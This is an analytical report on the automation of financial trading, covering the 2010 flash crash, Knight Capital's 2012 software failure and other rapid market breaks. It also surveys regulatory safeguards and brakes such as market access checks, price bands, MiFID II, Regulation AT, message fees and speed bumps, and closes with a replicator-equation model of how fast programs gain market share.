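*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes at length from the official account, a joint report by the SEC and the CFTC. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, on a day when prices were already falling, a fund manager began selling 75,000 E-mini futures, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned. People decided to sell, and an execution algorithm carried out the order, targeting 9% of the previous minute's trading volume regardless of price or time. According to the report, the same firm had earlier taken more than five hours to make a sale of this size, using manual trading and several algorithms that took account of price and time.

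Volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. If 10,000 contracts traded in one minute, the algorithm would sell 900 in the next. If fast traders then passed another 10,000 contracts back and forth among themselves, the algorithm would sell 1,800, even though no new investor had arrived to buy and hold them.

The official report gives a similar account. High-frequency firms and arbitrageurs bought some of the contracts at first, while the arbitrageurs also sold shares and index funds in New York. Between 2:41 and 2:44 the high-frequency firms sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had bought, and the price fell by about 3%. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

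By 2:45 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts. If it kept to its 9% target, the market was trading about 29,000 contracts a minute, about five times the average rate of the previous three days. At the average rate, the whole sale would have taken more than two hours.

Meanwhile, buyers were withdrawing. By 2:45:28, standing offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. In about half a second, sales of 1,100 contracts pushed the price down by more than 1%. Nearly half of that drop happened in five milliseconds and came from stop orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a level set in advance.

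CME's system then halted trading for five seconds, during which traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

Many individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent. Some market makers met their duty to keep quoting with "stub quotes", offers at absurd prices that they never expected anyone to accept. When the other offers disappeared, only these were left. A duty to quote therefore helps little in a crash unless it also limits how bad the quoted price can be.

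The New York Stock Exchange had switched Accenture to a slower form of trading at 2:46:10, less than two minutes before the one-cent trade. According to CME Group, orders then went to other exchanges, where there may have been fewer buyers. This fits the claim that one exchange can't slow a market by itself. CME Group had an interest in showing that the worst prices occurred outside its own market, but the timing supports its account because its futures were already recovering. By 3:08 most prices had returned to near their earlier levels.

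### Competing explanations of the crash

FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reported that Reuters had identified the seller as the fund manager Waddell & Reed, which said its trades were only about 1% of the day's volume. That figure is plausible but not very informative, because the algorithm was targeting 9% of volume during the fall, all of it sales.

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, covering more than 15,000 accounts. They picked out accounts that bought and sold all day on the first three days without building up large positions. They called the 16 most active of these high-frequency traders and the others, usually about 190, market makers. They then tested whether the relationship between each group's trading and the price changed during the crash.

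The market makers' behaviour changed while prices fell, but the high-frequency traders' behaviour showed no significant change. The high-frequency traders may still have made the crash worse. On the three ordinary days, they did about 34% of the selling by traders who accepted standing offers to buy, but 55% of it in the last 100 contracts before the best buying price dropped. They were good at selling just before a fall, and doing so would add to the selling pressure in a market that was running out of buyers.

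The two groups could also absorb little of the selling. Together they never held more than 6,000 contracts, while longer-term investors sold about 34,000 more contracts during the fall than other such investors bought. Arbitrageurs and other traders had to buy most of the difference.

The official report largely agrees with Kirilenko and colleagues, but the two aren't independent, because the report relied partly on an early draft of their paper. The paper also covers only completed trades, so it can't show how many offers the high-frequency traders withdrew. This matters a great deal because a lack of buyers helped cause the crash.

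*The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) puts more weight on the links between markets. Normally, when someone sells heavily in one market, arbitrageurs buy there and sell in another, so the seller indirectly reaches buyers in both. Menkveld (2017) explains that if arbitrageurs stop, the seller has only local buyers. INSEAD Knowledge reports supporting evidence: prices for the same share on different exchanges moved apart just before the crash, and the shares whose prices moved apart first also crashed first.

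That order of events is suggestive, but arbitrageurs may have stopped because they saw trouble coming. Kirilenko and colleagues also found that the most active arbitrageurs probably bought many futures during the fall, so the link between futures and shares must have held for at least part of it and may have failed only near the end.

A third explanation is deliberate manipulation. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in Britain, with spoofing, which means placing large orders with the intention of cancelling them. The CFTC alleged that his orders contributed directly to the crash, according to Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*. Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016, but his plea doesn't establish how much his orders contributed to the crash. He had used the same method on many other days without causing one.

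These explanations can all be partly right. Thin trading and false orders could have weakened the market before the big sale, and high-frequency traders and broken links could have worsened the sale's effect. Nobody can rerun the afternoon without one of them, so their relative importance remains uncertain.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight's system for sending out orders failed on 1 August 2012. Knight had stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending orders once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the system and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

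In late July 2012 a technician installed new software but missed one of the eight servers. The new software reused a signal that had once switched on Power Peg. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled customers' orders correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg. Without the counter, Power Peg kept buying or selling long after each order was complete.

In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 small orders. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. Knight lost more than $460 million getting rid of these positions. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% during the failure and Knight did over half of all trading.

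Knight had several chances to limit the damage. Before the market opened, its system sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning a Power Peg error, but they weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to the system that sent orders. Knight's positions grew by an average of nearly $2.5 million a second, so an automatic limit could have stopped the program almost at once.

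Senior staff saw the positions growing soon after the opening, but their screen didn't show the limits, and they couldn't quickly tell where the trades came from. They then removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those as well and made the loss bigger.

Competition may have played some part in Knight's failure. The software was for a new NYSE programme that the SEC approved on 3 July and that started on 1 August, so firms that wanted to join on the first day had less than a month after approval to finish preparing. But the SEC blamed missing safeguards, and the failure could have been prevented if a second technician had checked the installation. That check would have slowed Knight very little, so it's hard to argue that rivals forced the firm to skip it.

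### US government bonds in 2014 and the pound in 2016

On 15 October 2014, the price of US government bonds shot up and fell back between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m., about an hour after the day's main economic news. The U.S. Treasury and four other agencies investigated the swing in a joint staff report (U.S. Treasury, 2015). Banks cut back on market making and for a while posted few or no offers on one side of the market, according to InvestmentNews' *Banks and speed traders faulted for huge Oct. 15 Treasury price swing* (2015). High-frequency firms added to the swings with orders that cancelled each other out. But volume reached a record and trading never stopped, according to the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics. The investigators couldn't explain why so much trading continued, according to JD Supra.

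The pound fell by about 9% against the dollar early in the Asian trading day on 7 October 2016 and quickly recovered much of the loss. The BIS's *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* (2017) found several causes, including the time of day, when few people trade pounds. Stop orders added to the selling, as did traders who had to sell pounds to limit their risk on options. Salmon (2017), then head of markets at the Bank of England, said in a speech reposted as *Market Functioning* that both human and automated traders had withdrawn.

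In both episodes, the fast firms withdrew when other traders most needed them, but they weren't the only ones. In the bond market, the banks appear to have withdrawn further than the fast firms did.

### When programs react alike

Market makers' programs can make the same decision without copying one another, because they track the same prices and their owners all want to avoid large losses. Suppose ten firms each let their program hold at most 400 contracts. The programs can buy everything if investors sell 3,000 contracts, but if investors sell 5,000, every program reaches its limit after the first 4,000, and some may start selling to reduce their risk. Investors then have to find other buyers for the last 1,000, possibly at much lower prices.

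An automatic position limit would have saved Knight hundreds of millions of dollars, but in this example the same kind of limit makes a crash worse. Each firm benefits from its own limit and bears only a small part of the damage when all the firms stop buying at once. Competition gives a firm little reason to keep buying to support the market, since it would bear the losses while its rivals shared the benefit.

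Chaboud and colleagues found that computers' trades on the currency platform EBS were more correlated than people's. They give the example of 16 August 2007, when the yen rose sharply against the dollar at about 6 a.m. and noon, New York time. Both times, programs as a group sold dollars heavily, mostly to people. People started more trades than programs did, but the purchases and sales they started nearly cancelled out. After noon, people began buying dollars, and part of the yen's rise reversed.

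Many of those programs were probably closing the same bet. Investors had borrowed yen at low interest rates to buy assets that paid more, a strategy called the carry trade. When the yen rises, these loans become more expensive to repay, so investors rush to buy yen, which pushes it up further. But such buying had already caused sharp rises in the yen in the late 1990s, before EBS allowed programs to trade. In October 1998, for example, the dollar lost more than a tenth of its value against the yen in a few days.

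The paper did not find that programs raised average volatility, which is compatible with this correlation because trading alike can be harmless or even useful. If the euro-yen rate is out of line and twenty programs rush to correct it, they all trade in the same direction and push the price to where it should be. Trading alike becomes dangerous when the programs all sell for reasons unrelated to value.

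That danger may be greater in later markets than the 2007 evidence suggests. Programs then did only about a third of the trading in dollar-yen, so plenty of people could take the other side of their trades. In a market where programs do 80% of the trading, they would mostly have to trade with other programs that used different strategies.

### Crashes and blunders among people

Markets run by people also broke down. On 28 May 1962, long before computers traded shares, the Dow index fell by 5.7% with no obvious cause, then recovered the whole loss within two trading days. In October 1987 the Dow fell by 22.6% in a day. Some Nasdaq dealers ignored their telephones during that crash, a failure no program caused, and several NYSE specialists ran out of money to buy shares.

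Computers also played a part in the 1987 crash. Many pension funds had bought "portfolio insurance", a strategy that used a formula to sell more futures as prices fell. Computers worked out how much to sell, and people in the Chicago pits made the trades. On the day of the crash, these funds sold about $4 billion of futures, close to the size of the 2010 order but in a much smaller market. So investors following similar rules could cause a crash even when people carried out every futures trade by hand.

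People have also caused losses like Knight's at single firms. In 1995 Nick Leeson, who traded futures on the floor of Singapore's exchange, bankrupted Barings, a British bank, by losing £827 million. He had hidden his losses for more than two years in an account meant for correcting errors. In 2005 an employee of the Japanese broker Mizuho Securities meant to sell one share for 610,000 yen but instead offered 610,000 shares for one yen each. The typing mistake cost about 40 billion yen, or over $300 million. Barings lost more than Knight did, but its managers had years to catch Leeson, while Knight's managers had only minutes to respond.

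| Episode | Size of fall | Time it took | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| US shares, May 1962 | 5.7% | A day | Within two trading days |
| US shares, October 1987 | 22.6% | A day | More than a year |
| US shares, May 2010 | About 9% at worst | Mostly minutes | Largely within half an hour; about 3% down at the close |
| The pound, October 2016 | About 9% | Minutes | Much of it within minutes |
| Japanese shares, August 2024 | 12.4% | A day | Most of it the next day |

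Japan's stock market fall on 5 August 2024 was the country's worst since 1987, and it happened while investors were again closing carry trades in yen. Programs do much of the trading in Tokyo, but investors also had reasons to sell that were unrelated to automation. Japan's central bank had just raised interest rates, and weak US jobs figures had alarmed investors. An automated market can still have the kind of day-long crash that happened before automation.

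The sudden breaks of 2010 and 2016 were clearly faster than the earlier ones. It is harder to establish whether such breaks also became more frequent. The BIS's *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017) describes the pound's fall as one of an apparent series that was affecting more markets than before. One plausible reason for an increase is that banks and other traditional intermediaries had arguably become less able to take on risk, as BIS researchers wrote in 2018. They considered it an open question how much the newer trading firms made up for this.

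But researchers also became much better at finding brief crashes. Modern exchanges record every trade to a tiny fraction of a second, so a fall that lasts 20 seconds shows up clearly. In a busy trading pit, a few bad prices might have looked like confusion or a recording mistake. A fair count would apply one definition to comparable price records from before and after automation, such as a fall of at least 5% that mostly reverses within half an hour. Even that definition would be more likely to catch crashes in fast markets, because people trading by telephone might have needed a whole day to make and correct the same mistake.

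## How did regulators and exchanges respond, and did anything slow the handover?

No country is known to have clearly reduced the share of trading done by programs, though China seems to have kept it unusually low. Most of the rules that followed the crashes and failures of 2010–2012 were safeguards, which allow automated trading but limit the damage when it goes wrong. Regulators and exchanges have also tried brakes, which make speed less valuable or orders more expensive. The best-measured brake, a Canadian fee on messages, reduced high-frequency trading but also raised investors' costs.

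### Checks before an order reaches the exchange

Until 2011, some US brokers let clients send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, with no checks on the way. Traders called this "naked" access and liked it because checks delayed their orders. The SEC voted to ban it on 3 November 2010, as WatersTechnology reported in *SEC Scraps Naked Access*. The SEC had proposed the ban that January, so the flash crash in May can't have prompted the proposal.

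The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or private network, including those that let customers use their access. The broker's system must reject orders that exceed a preset limit or look like mistakes. For example, if a client has used $4.8 million of a $5 million limit, the system must block a new order for $300,000.

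Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Unfiltered market access and liquidity*, studied what happened when the last part of the rule took effect in November 2011. The checks delayed orders, and some strategies that depended on speed left the market. Market makers then had more time to update their offers, so they lost less to better-informed traders and passed the whole saving on to investors through lower trading costs. But the market makers who benefited were mostly using programs, so the rule did little to return trading to people.

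The rule was fully in force when Knight Capital failed in August 2012. Knight had a limit, but it wasn't connected to the firm's order system. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule. FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulatory body, now recommends in its *Market Access Rule* guidance that firms test whether their automatic blocks work and keep records of why they still use each limit.

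### Trading halts and price bands

US exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts in 1988, after the previous year's crash. Five weeks after the flash crash, they introduced their first common system for halting individual shares, a five-minute pause in trading for any S&P 500 stock whose price moved 10% within five minutes. They banned market makers' "stub quotes" in December 2010.

From April 2013, exchanges phased in price bands, which block trades too far from the recent price, whereas a pause triggered by such a trade comes too late to prevent it. For a large company, the band is normally 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. If the average is $40, no exchange may trade the share below $38 or above $42. If somebody offers to sell at $38 and nobody buys within 15 seconds, trading pauses everywhere for five minutes, which gives people time to decide whether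 the price makes sense.

The price bands caused problems of their own on 24 August 2015, when they triggered nearly 1,300 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Traders struggled to value funds whose holdings had stopped trading, and some funds fell much further than the shares they held. Exchanges later changed how they restart trading in a share or fund after a pause.

China had a worse experience with market-wide halts in January 2016. Its new system stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market on two of its first four days, the second time within about half an hour of the opening, and the regulator then suspended it. Because the two limits were so close together, investors had good reason to sell quickly after the first halt, while they still could. The American system halts trading after falls of 7%, 13% and 20%. It did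 so four times in March 2020 without a similar collapse, though nobody can know how prices would have moved without the halts.

Another US safeguard, Regulation SCI, has since November 2015 required exchanges, clearing houses and the largest private trading networks to test their computer systems, keep backups and report serious failures to the SEC. Its effect is hard to measure because failures weren't reported consistently before the rule. It doesn't cover most trading firms' own systems. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

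### Europe's duty to test and switch off algorithms

The EU's rules cover more of what happens inside trading firms. Since January 2018, MiFID II has required firms that use algorithms to notify their regulator, test the algorithms, watch them while they trade, and be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. High-frequency firms that trade with their own money need a licence. Exchanges must be able to halt trading and must limit how many orders a member sends for each trade it makes.

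ESMA concluded in 2021 that these rules had achieved their aims, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA publishes MiFID II/MiFIR review report on algo trading*. The rules were not meant to reduce automated trading, and high-frequency trading's share of EU equity trading hardly changed in their first two years.

In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order to sell $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, but an execution algorithm received the rest and sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. Nordic share prices briefly plunged. British regulators, who had kept the EU's rules after Brexit, fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024.

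The crash led ESMA and national regulators to examine firms' pre-trade controls that year. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had such controls, but these varied and weren't always robust. ESMA responded with more detailed guidance. A firm should test that its systems can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months, so one that peaked at 50,000 messages a second should test for 100,000. It must also retest an algorithm after a material change, which ESMA suggests could include using the algorithm in a new market or retraining a machine-learning model. ESMA warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change.

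A firm that uses somebody else's algorithm remains responsible for it and should be able to stop it without the supplier's consent. If only the supplier can stop the algorithm, the firm can't reverse the handover and take back control. But the briefing isn't binding, and it contains no recommendation that firms automate less.

Some Asian countries have adopted similar safeguards. Japan has required high-speed traders to register since 2018. In 2025, India introduced a framework for small investors' algorithms that requires each algorithmic order to carry an identifier from the exchange.

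### Regulation AT, 2015–2020

The CFTC spent almost five years on comparable rules for US futures before abandoning them. In November 2015 its commissioners voted unanimously to propose Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT). It would have required risk checks on algorithmic orders at the trading firm, the clearing broker that guaranteed the firm's trades, and the exchange. Firms would also have needed to test and monitor their programs, send exchanges an annual report, and keep their source code available for the CFTC to inspect without a subpoena.

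Massad, then chairman of the CFTC, argued that even a small firm's faulty algorithm could cause a significant problem. CFTC staff estimated that about 35% of futures trading came from traders who connected directly to exchanges and weren't registered with the agency. Regulation AT, as proposed, would have required these traders to register if they used algorithms to trade for themselves. Massad said that many larger firms already followed most of the proposal's requirements. Regulation AT was a safeguard from the start, since he left for further study whether the speed of algorithmic trading serves markets best.

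The industry's strongest objections concerned source code, registration and cost. Trading firms keep their code secret and feared leaks. In a comment letter summarised by the firm DSG, the FIA argued that the danger comes from algorithms rather than from a firm's registration status. Olam, an agricultural trading company, complained that the definition could include simple spreadsheets and macros.

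Two fund managers' associations objected that the proposal would have treated breaches of a firm's own internal rules as compliance problems, so a cautious firm might loosen its rules to the legal minimum. The risk is real, because a firm with a $2 million limit would breach it more often than a firm with a $20 million limit.

Americans for Financial Reform, a campaign group, supported registration and also wanted the CFTC to define high-frequency trading. Better Markets, another group, wanted a broader definition of direct access. There was more agreement about the checks. The FIA wanted them on all electronic orders, whether or not an algorithm produced them.

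The CFTC made large concessions in its revised proposal of November 2016, which reduced the three levels of checks to two and let trading firms delegate their checks to a broker. It replaced the annual reports with a simpler certification, but extended the checks to all electronic orders. A minimum trading volume cut the number of firms covered from an earlier estimate of 420 to about 120. Some commenters had expected the original version to cover thousands. CFTC staff could no longer demand source code themselves and would need a subpoena or a special request approved by the commissioners.

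The industry still considered the revised rules too prescriptive. The presidential election days after the revision also changed the CFTC's leadership. J. Christopher Giancarlo, who had voted against the revision, became chairman in 2017, and the proposal stalled. In June 2020 the commissioners voted 3–2 to withdraw it.

The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) sets out the reasons for and against dropping the proposal. Heath Tarbert, by then chairman, argued that the proposal would have fixed a list of controls from 2015 in place while technology changed. He also rejected the assumption behind it that automated trading was inherently riskier than other electronic trading, since people can disrupt a market with a typing mistake. He said exchanges understood the risks better than the regulator and had their own reasons to control them. Another commissioner, Brian Quintenz,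 thought demanding source code without a subpoena was probably unconstitutional.

Rostin Behnam, who voted against withdrawal, pointed to September and October 2019, when the data generated by trading in CME's Eurodollar futures reportedly increased tenfold. CME raised its penalties for excessive messages and disconnected repeat offenders. Behnam thought a CFTC rule could well have prevented the episode. But the episode also supports Tarbert's argument, because CME acted within weeks when its own systems were under strain. An exchange has less reason to act when the harm falls on other markets, as it can in a flash crash.

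In December 2020, the CFTC adopted three "risk principles" in place of Regulation AT. They apply only to exchanges, which must have rules to prevent and limit disruptions from electronic trading, check all electronic orders before they trade, and report significant disruptions. When it proposed the principles, the CFTC believed exchanges were already dealing with most, if not all, of these risks. Behnam reasonably asked whether the principles did more than create "a box to check".

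The industry was able to defeat Regulation AT, a demanding safeguard. The proposal set no limit on trading speed or on the share of trading done by programs, so its defeat isn't evidence that a regulator tried and failed to slow automation.

### Message fees in Canada

On 1 April 2012 IIROC, which regulated Canadian brokers and trading, began charging its members for every message they sent to an exchange, including orders and cancellations. It wanted to recover its costs, not to discourage fast trading, but the fee fell mostly on high-frequency firms. If the regulator had to recover $1 million a month and members sent a billion messages, each message would cost a tenth of a cent. A market maker that sent 200 million messages would pay $200,000, even if few led to trades, while a broker that sent 100,000 for its clients would pay $100.

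In *Do Retail Investors Suffer from High Frequency Traders?*, Malinova, Park and Riordan (2012) found that trades, quotes and cancellations fell by 30%, and that high-frequency market makers cut their orders even more. Bid–ask spreads widened by 13%. Effective spreads rose by 9% for small investors, and large investors' costs on orders for immediate trading rose by almost 29%.

The estimates vary between versions of the paper. The November 2013 draft, *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?*, estimated that spreads widened by 9% and found no change in what small investors paid for immediate trades. Korajczyk and Murphy's *High Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (2019) found that daily high-frequency message traffic fell by about 20% after the fee. The size of the effects is therefore uncertain, but both versions by Malinova and colleagues found wider spreads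 and higher costs for large investors.

An early abstract of the same research, *Do Retail Traders Suffer From High Frequency Traders?*, also reports that high-frequency traders' share of market activity fell. This is the clearest measured case of a rule reducing that share, but it doesn't show that people did more of the trading. The share could have fallen because programs updated their offers less often. The wider spreads also suggest that neither people nor programs fully replaced the missing offers at the old prices.

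The Canadian fee and the US market access rule had opposite effects on costs, probably because they affected different traders. The US rule removed some of the fast traders who hit outdated offers, which helped market makers. The Canadian fee made it more expensive for market makers to keep their offers up to date.

### The French and Italian taxes

In August 2012, France introduced a 0.2% tax on purchases of shares in large French companies, and it has since raised the rate to 0.4%. Italy introduced a similar tax in 2013. Both countries also taxed orders that high-frequency traders cancelled or changed within half a second, if these exceeded a set proportion of their orders. The rate was 0.01% of the orders' value in France and 0.02% in Italy.

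The main French tax applies only to shares that the buyer still holds at the end of the day, and market making is exempt. A high-frequency firm that buys and sells all day and ends with no shares owes no tax. Without these limits, the tax would probably have been large enough to stop high-frequency trading, because it originally came to €20 on a €10,000 purchase, while a market maker earning half of a 0.1% spread would make €5. The tax on cancelled orders applied only to firms operating in France, which excluded most of the big high-frequency firms, and it raised almost no money.

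In a 2017 paper on the French tax, the economists Colliard and Hoffmann found that lower trading volume made the market somewhat less liquid. They found no evidence that the tax improved the market by driving out harmful traders.

France had reason to worry about trading moving abroad. Sweden taxed share trading from 1984 and doubled the rate in 1986, and by 1990 more than half of the trading in Swedish shares had moved to London. Sweden abolished the tax in 1991. France made its main tax harder to escape by applying it to French companies' shares wherever they trade. France could have taxed fast trading in those shares the same way, so fear of losing business doesn't fully explain why its tax on cancelled orders was so easy to avoid.

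### Speed bumps

The US exchange IEX sends incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled cable, which delays them by 350 microseconds. When a share's price changes on other exchanges, IEX can use that time to update some of its standing orders before a fast trader's order reaches them. IEX opened as a private trading network in 2013, and the SEC approved it as an exchange in June 2016 despite opposition from rival exchanges and some trading firms.

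The delay makes latency arbitrage harder, but it is too short to help human traders, whose reactions take more than 500 times as long. IEX has also remained small, at around 3% of US share trading. The NYSE copied the delay on one of its smaller exchanges in 2017 and dropped it two years later.

Some exchanges delay only the traders who accept standing offers. Canada's Alpha exchange introduced such a delay, lasting one to three milliseconds, in 2015, and researchers disagree about whether it raised trading costs elsewhere in Canada. The SEC rejected such a delay at a Cboe exchange in 2020 because Cboe hadn't shown that the delay would be fair to traders.

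The currency platform EBS tried to help its slower customers too. In 2012 it enlarged its price steps after complaints that programs were undercutting people by tiny amounts. The next year it began collecting messages for a few milliseconds and shuffling their order, so that arriving slightly earlier no longer guaranteed being processed first. Algorithms nonetheless submitted most orders by 2018, so the changes may have slowed their growth but didn't bring back a market run by people.

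### Batch auctions and the decline of continuous trading in Europe

Budish, Cramton and Shim wanted exchanges to replace continuous trading, which handles orders one at a time, with frequent batch auctions, each at a single price. Taiwan's stock exchange had long run roughly this kind of auction, most recently every five seconds. In March 2020 it switched to continuous trading, which most large exchanges use, ending one of the few full-scale examples of this way to slow the handover.

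Batch auctions have grown in Europe, though they work differently there. An auction starts when somebody submits an order or the system finds a possible match, and it lasts only milliseconds, according to ESMA's *Call for evidence on the market structure of European equity markets* (April 2026). Using transaction reports from the previous four years, ESMA found that continuous trading on public order books had fallen by about ten percentage points as a share of total turnover.

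| Way of trading EU shares | Share of turnover, 2022 | Share of turnover, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous trading on traditional exchanges | 35% | 27% |
| Continuous trading on other public venues | 19.4% | 17.7% |
| Closing and other scheduled auctions | 18% | 19.3% |
| Frequent batch auctions | 3.1% | 6.2% |
| Systematic internalisers | 5.4% | 8.9% |
| Venues that don't show orders before trading ("dark" trading) | 4.4% | 4.9% |

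Systematic internalisers are banks and trading firms that fill clients' orders from their own accounts, as wholesalers do in America. The table leaves out privately negotiated and some other trades. *EU Market Structure Monthly* (2026), published by the trading firm Virtu, gives continuous trading a larger share, 52% in April 2026, but its breakdown has no category for internalisers.

Some respondents to ESMA said batch auctions were attractive because they reduced the speed race. But other rules also encouraged their use. When the EU first capped dark trading in 2018, batch auctions rose from about 0.5% of trading on EU venues in January to 2.4% in August. After a new cap suspended some dark trading in 355 shares in October 2025, batch auctions in those shares increased again. ESMA also found that every batch auction system did at least 40% of its trades at prices between the standard price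 steps, which may be another attraction. So at least part of the growth probably came from traders trying to get around other rules.

Trading can stay automated despite this shift, because programs can send orders to auctions and internalisers can use programs to set their prices. ESMA's figures measure where trades happen and don't separate people from machines. If the trend continues, the race to hit outdated offers could become less important while the automated share of trading stays the same or rises.

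The decline of continuous trading also worries BETTER FINANCE (2026), a federation representing individual investors. Internalisers and many batch auctions rely on prices from public order books, and the federation warns that those prices could become less reliable as trading moves elsewhere. The banks' association AFME (2026) supports the European Commission's decision not to steer trading towards particular venues. Its members include banks that run internalisers, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome. ESMA (2026) says that European share markets still work well overall.

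### How long the rules took

The lags below run from the first widely visible problem to the date when a rule took effect.

| Visible problem | Response | In force | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash of October 1987 | US market-wide trading halts | October 1988 | 1 year |
| Flash crash, May 2010 | US pauses in large companies' shares | June 2010 | 5 weeks |
| Flash crash, May 2010 | US ban on stub quotes | December 2010 | 7 months |
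| Flash crash, May 2010 | US price bands | From April 2013 | 2 years 11 months |
| Flash crash, May 2010 | German law on high-frequency trading | May 2013 | 3 years |
| Flash crash, May 2010 | MiFID II | January 2018 | 7 years 8 months |
| Flash crash, May 2010 | CFTC risk principles for exchanges | 2021 | About 11 years |
| Unchecked access to US exchanges, by January 2010 | Market access rule | Fully by November 2011 | At least 1 year 10 months |
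| Nasdaq's system failure during Facebook's flotation, May 2012 | Regulation SCI | November 2015 | 3 years 6 months |
| Nordic flash crash, May 2022 | ESMA briefing | February 2026, not binding | 3 years 9 months so far |

Exchanges made narrow changes to their own trading rules within weeks or months. Rules governing trading firms' internal operations usually took years, especially when many countries or a divided commission had to agree. This mostly supports the prediction that regulation comes late. High-frequency trading already made up about half of US share volume before the flash crash, so most of the lags would be longer if measured from the spread of automation. The market access rule is a partial exception, because the SEC proposed it before the crash.

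### Why brakes were rare

China has imposed the strongest restrictions. After its share prices crashed in 2015, its financial futures exchange limited most traders to opening ten contracts a day and sharply raised the fee for closing a position on the same day. Trading in share-index futures fell by about 99% from its peak. The restrictions must have removed much of the automated trading, but they also removed nearly all the human trading.

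China's share market is a better example. Investors there can't sell a share on the day they buy it, which rules out most ordinary high-frequency market making. Programs accounted for about 29% of trading by value in 2024, according to official figures, far below the levels in Europe or in US futures. Small investors do much of the trading, which also helps explain the low share. The regulator said the number of high-frequency accounts fell by more than 20% in the first half of that year, to about 1,600, but this doesn't show whether programs' share of trading fell. Since July 2025, exchanges have been able to charge higher fees to accounts that send at least 300 orders and cancellations in a second or 20,000 in a day.

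China can do this more easily than most countries because it restricts the movement of money across its borders and its exchanges hardly compete with each other. If one American exchange slows trading and the others don't, it risks losing the fast market makers who often post the best prices, and then the investors who want those prices. It may also lose income from selling fast connections. IEX's small market share and the NYSE's abandoned speed bump fit this explanation, although the NYSE experiment was too small to be strong evidence.

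Competition doesn't explain every decision not to slow trading. CME faces little competition for its main futures contracts and could probably slow those markets without losing much business, but it has chosen not to. Regulators could also keep exchanges that slow trading from losing business to domestic rivals by imposing the same restriction on every exchange in the country, as they did with price bands. No major Western regulator has required speed bumps or batch auctions on every exchange.

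## What numbers can a model of competitive handover take from this record?

US futures data give a usable range for how fast programs gain share once they do much of the trading. The data are a much weaker guide to where that share will level off, and they hardly separate the effect of competition from that of lower costs.

### The simplest model

Call the volume traded by programs *A* and the volume traded by people *M*. Assume that each kind of trader expands in line with its profits, and that programs earn *r* more a year than people on the same capital. If manual volume grows at rate *g*, automated volume grows at *g* + *r*, so the ratio *A*/*M* grows at rate *r*. The programs' share, *s* = *A*/(*A* + *M*), then changes at the rate

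d*s*/d*t* = *r s*(1 − *s*).

This is the two-type case of the replicator equation, which biologists use for populations that reproduce at different speeds. The programs' share follows an S-shaped curve over time. With *r* = 0.2, it grows by about 1.8 percentage points a year when it is at 10%, 5 points at 50%, and 1.8 again at 90%.

Since *A*/*M* equals *s*/(1 − *s*), the natural logarithm of *s*/(1 − *s*) should rise by *r* every year, whatever the share. Plotted against time, it should form a straight line, which is easier to check than a curve. Two shares at known dates are enough to calculate *r*.

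In metals futures, programs had 54.1% of volume in the two years to October 2016 and 67.6% in the next two, according to Haynes and Roberts. The increase in the logarithm is

ln(0.676/0.324) − ln(0.541/0.459) = 0.735 − 0.164 = 0.571.

The midpoints of the two periods are two years apart, so the slope is 0.571/2, or about 0.29 a year. The table gives the same calculation for each main group.

| Futures group | Share, 2014–16 | Share, 2016–18 | Slope per year | Slope counting only electronic trades |
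|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metals | 54.1% | 67.6% | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Energy | 57.5% | 66.5% | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Farm products | 48.5% | 55.5% | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Interest rates | 66.8% | 71.2% | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Currencies | 82.7% | 84.4% | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Share indexes | 71.6% | 73.7% | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The automated share takes 2 ln 9/*r* years to go from 10% to 90%, which is about 15 years at the metals rate and 83 at the share-index rate. Leaving out pit trades and privately negotiated trades lowers the energy slope, because part of the rise in the automated share came from a decline in those trades. Leaving them out makes little difference in the other groups.

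### Why one rate doesn't fit

The slope tends to be smaller where programs already have a larger share, although farm products are an exception. If every group had grown at the average rate of 0.14, programs would have reached 61% in metals (the actual share was 67.6%), 77% in share indexes (actual 73.7%) and 86% in currencies (actual 84.4%). Haynes and Roberts counted all of CME's futures volume, so these gaps aren't sampling error.

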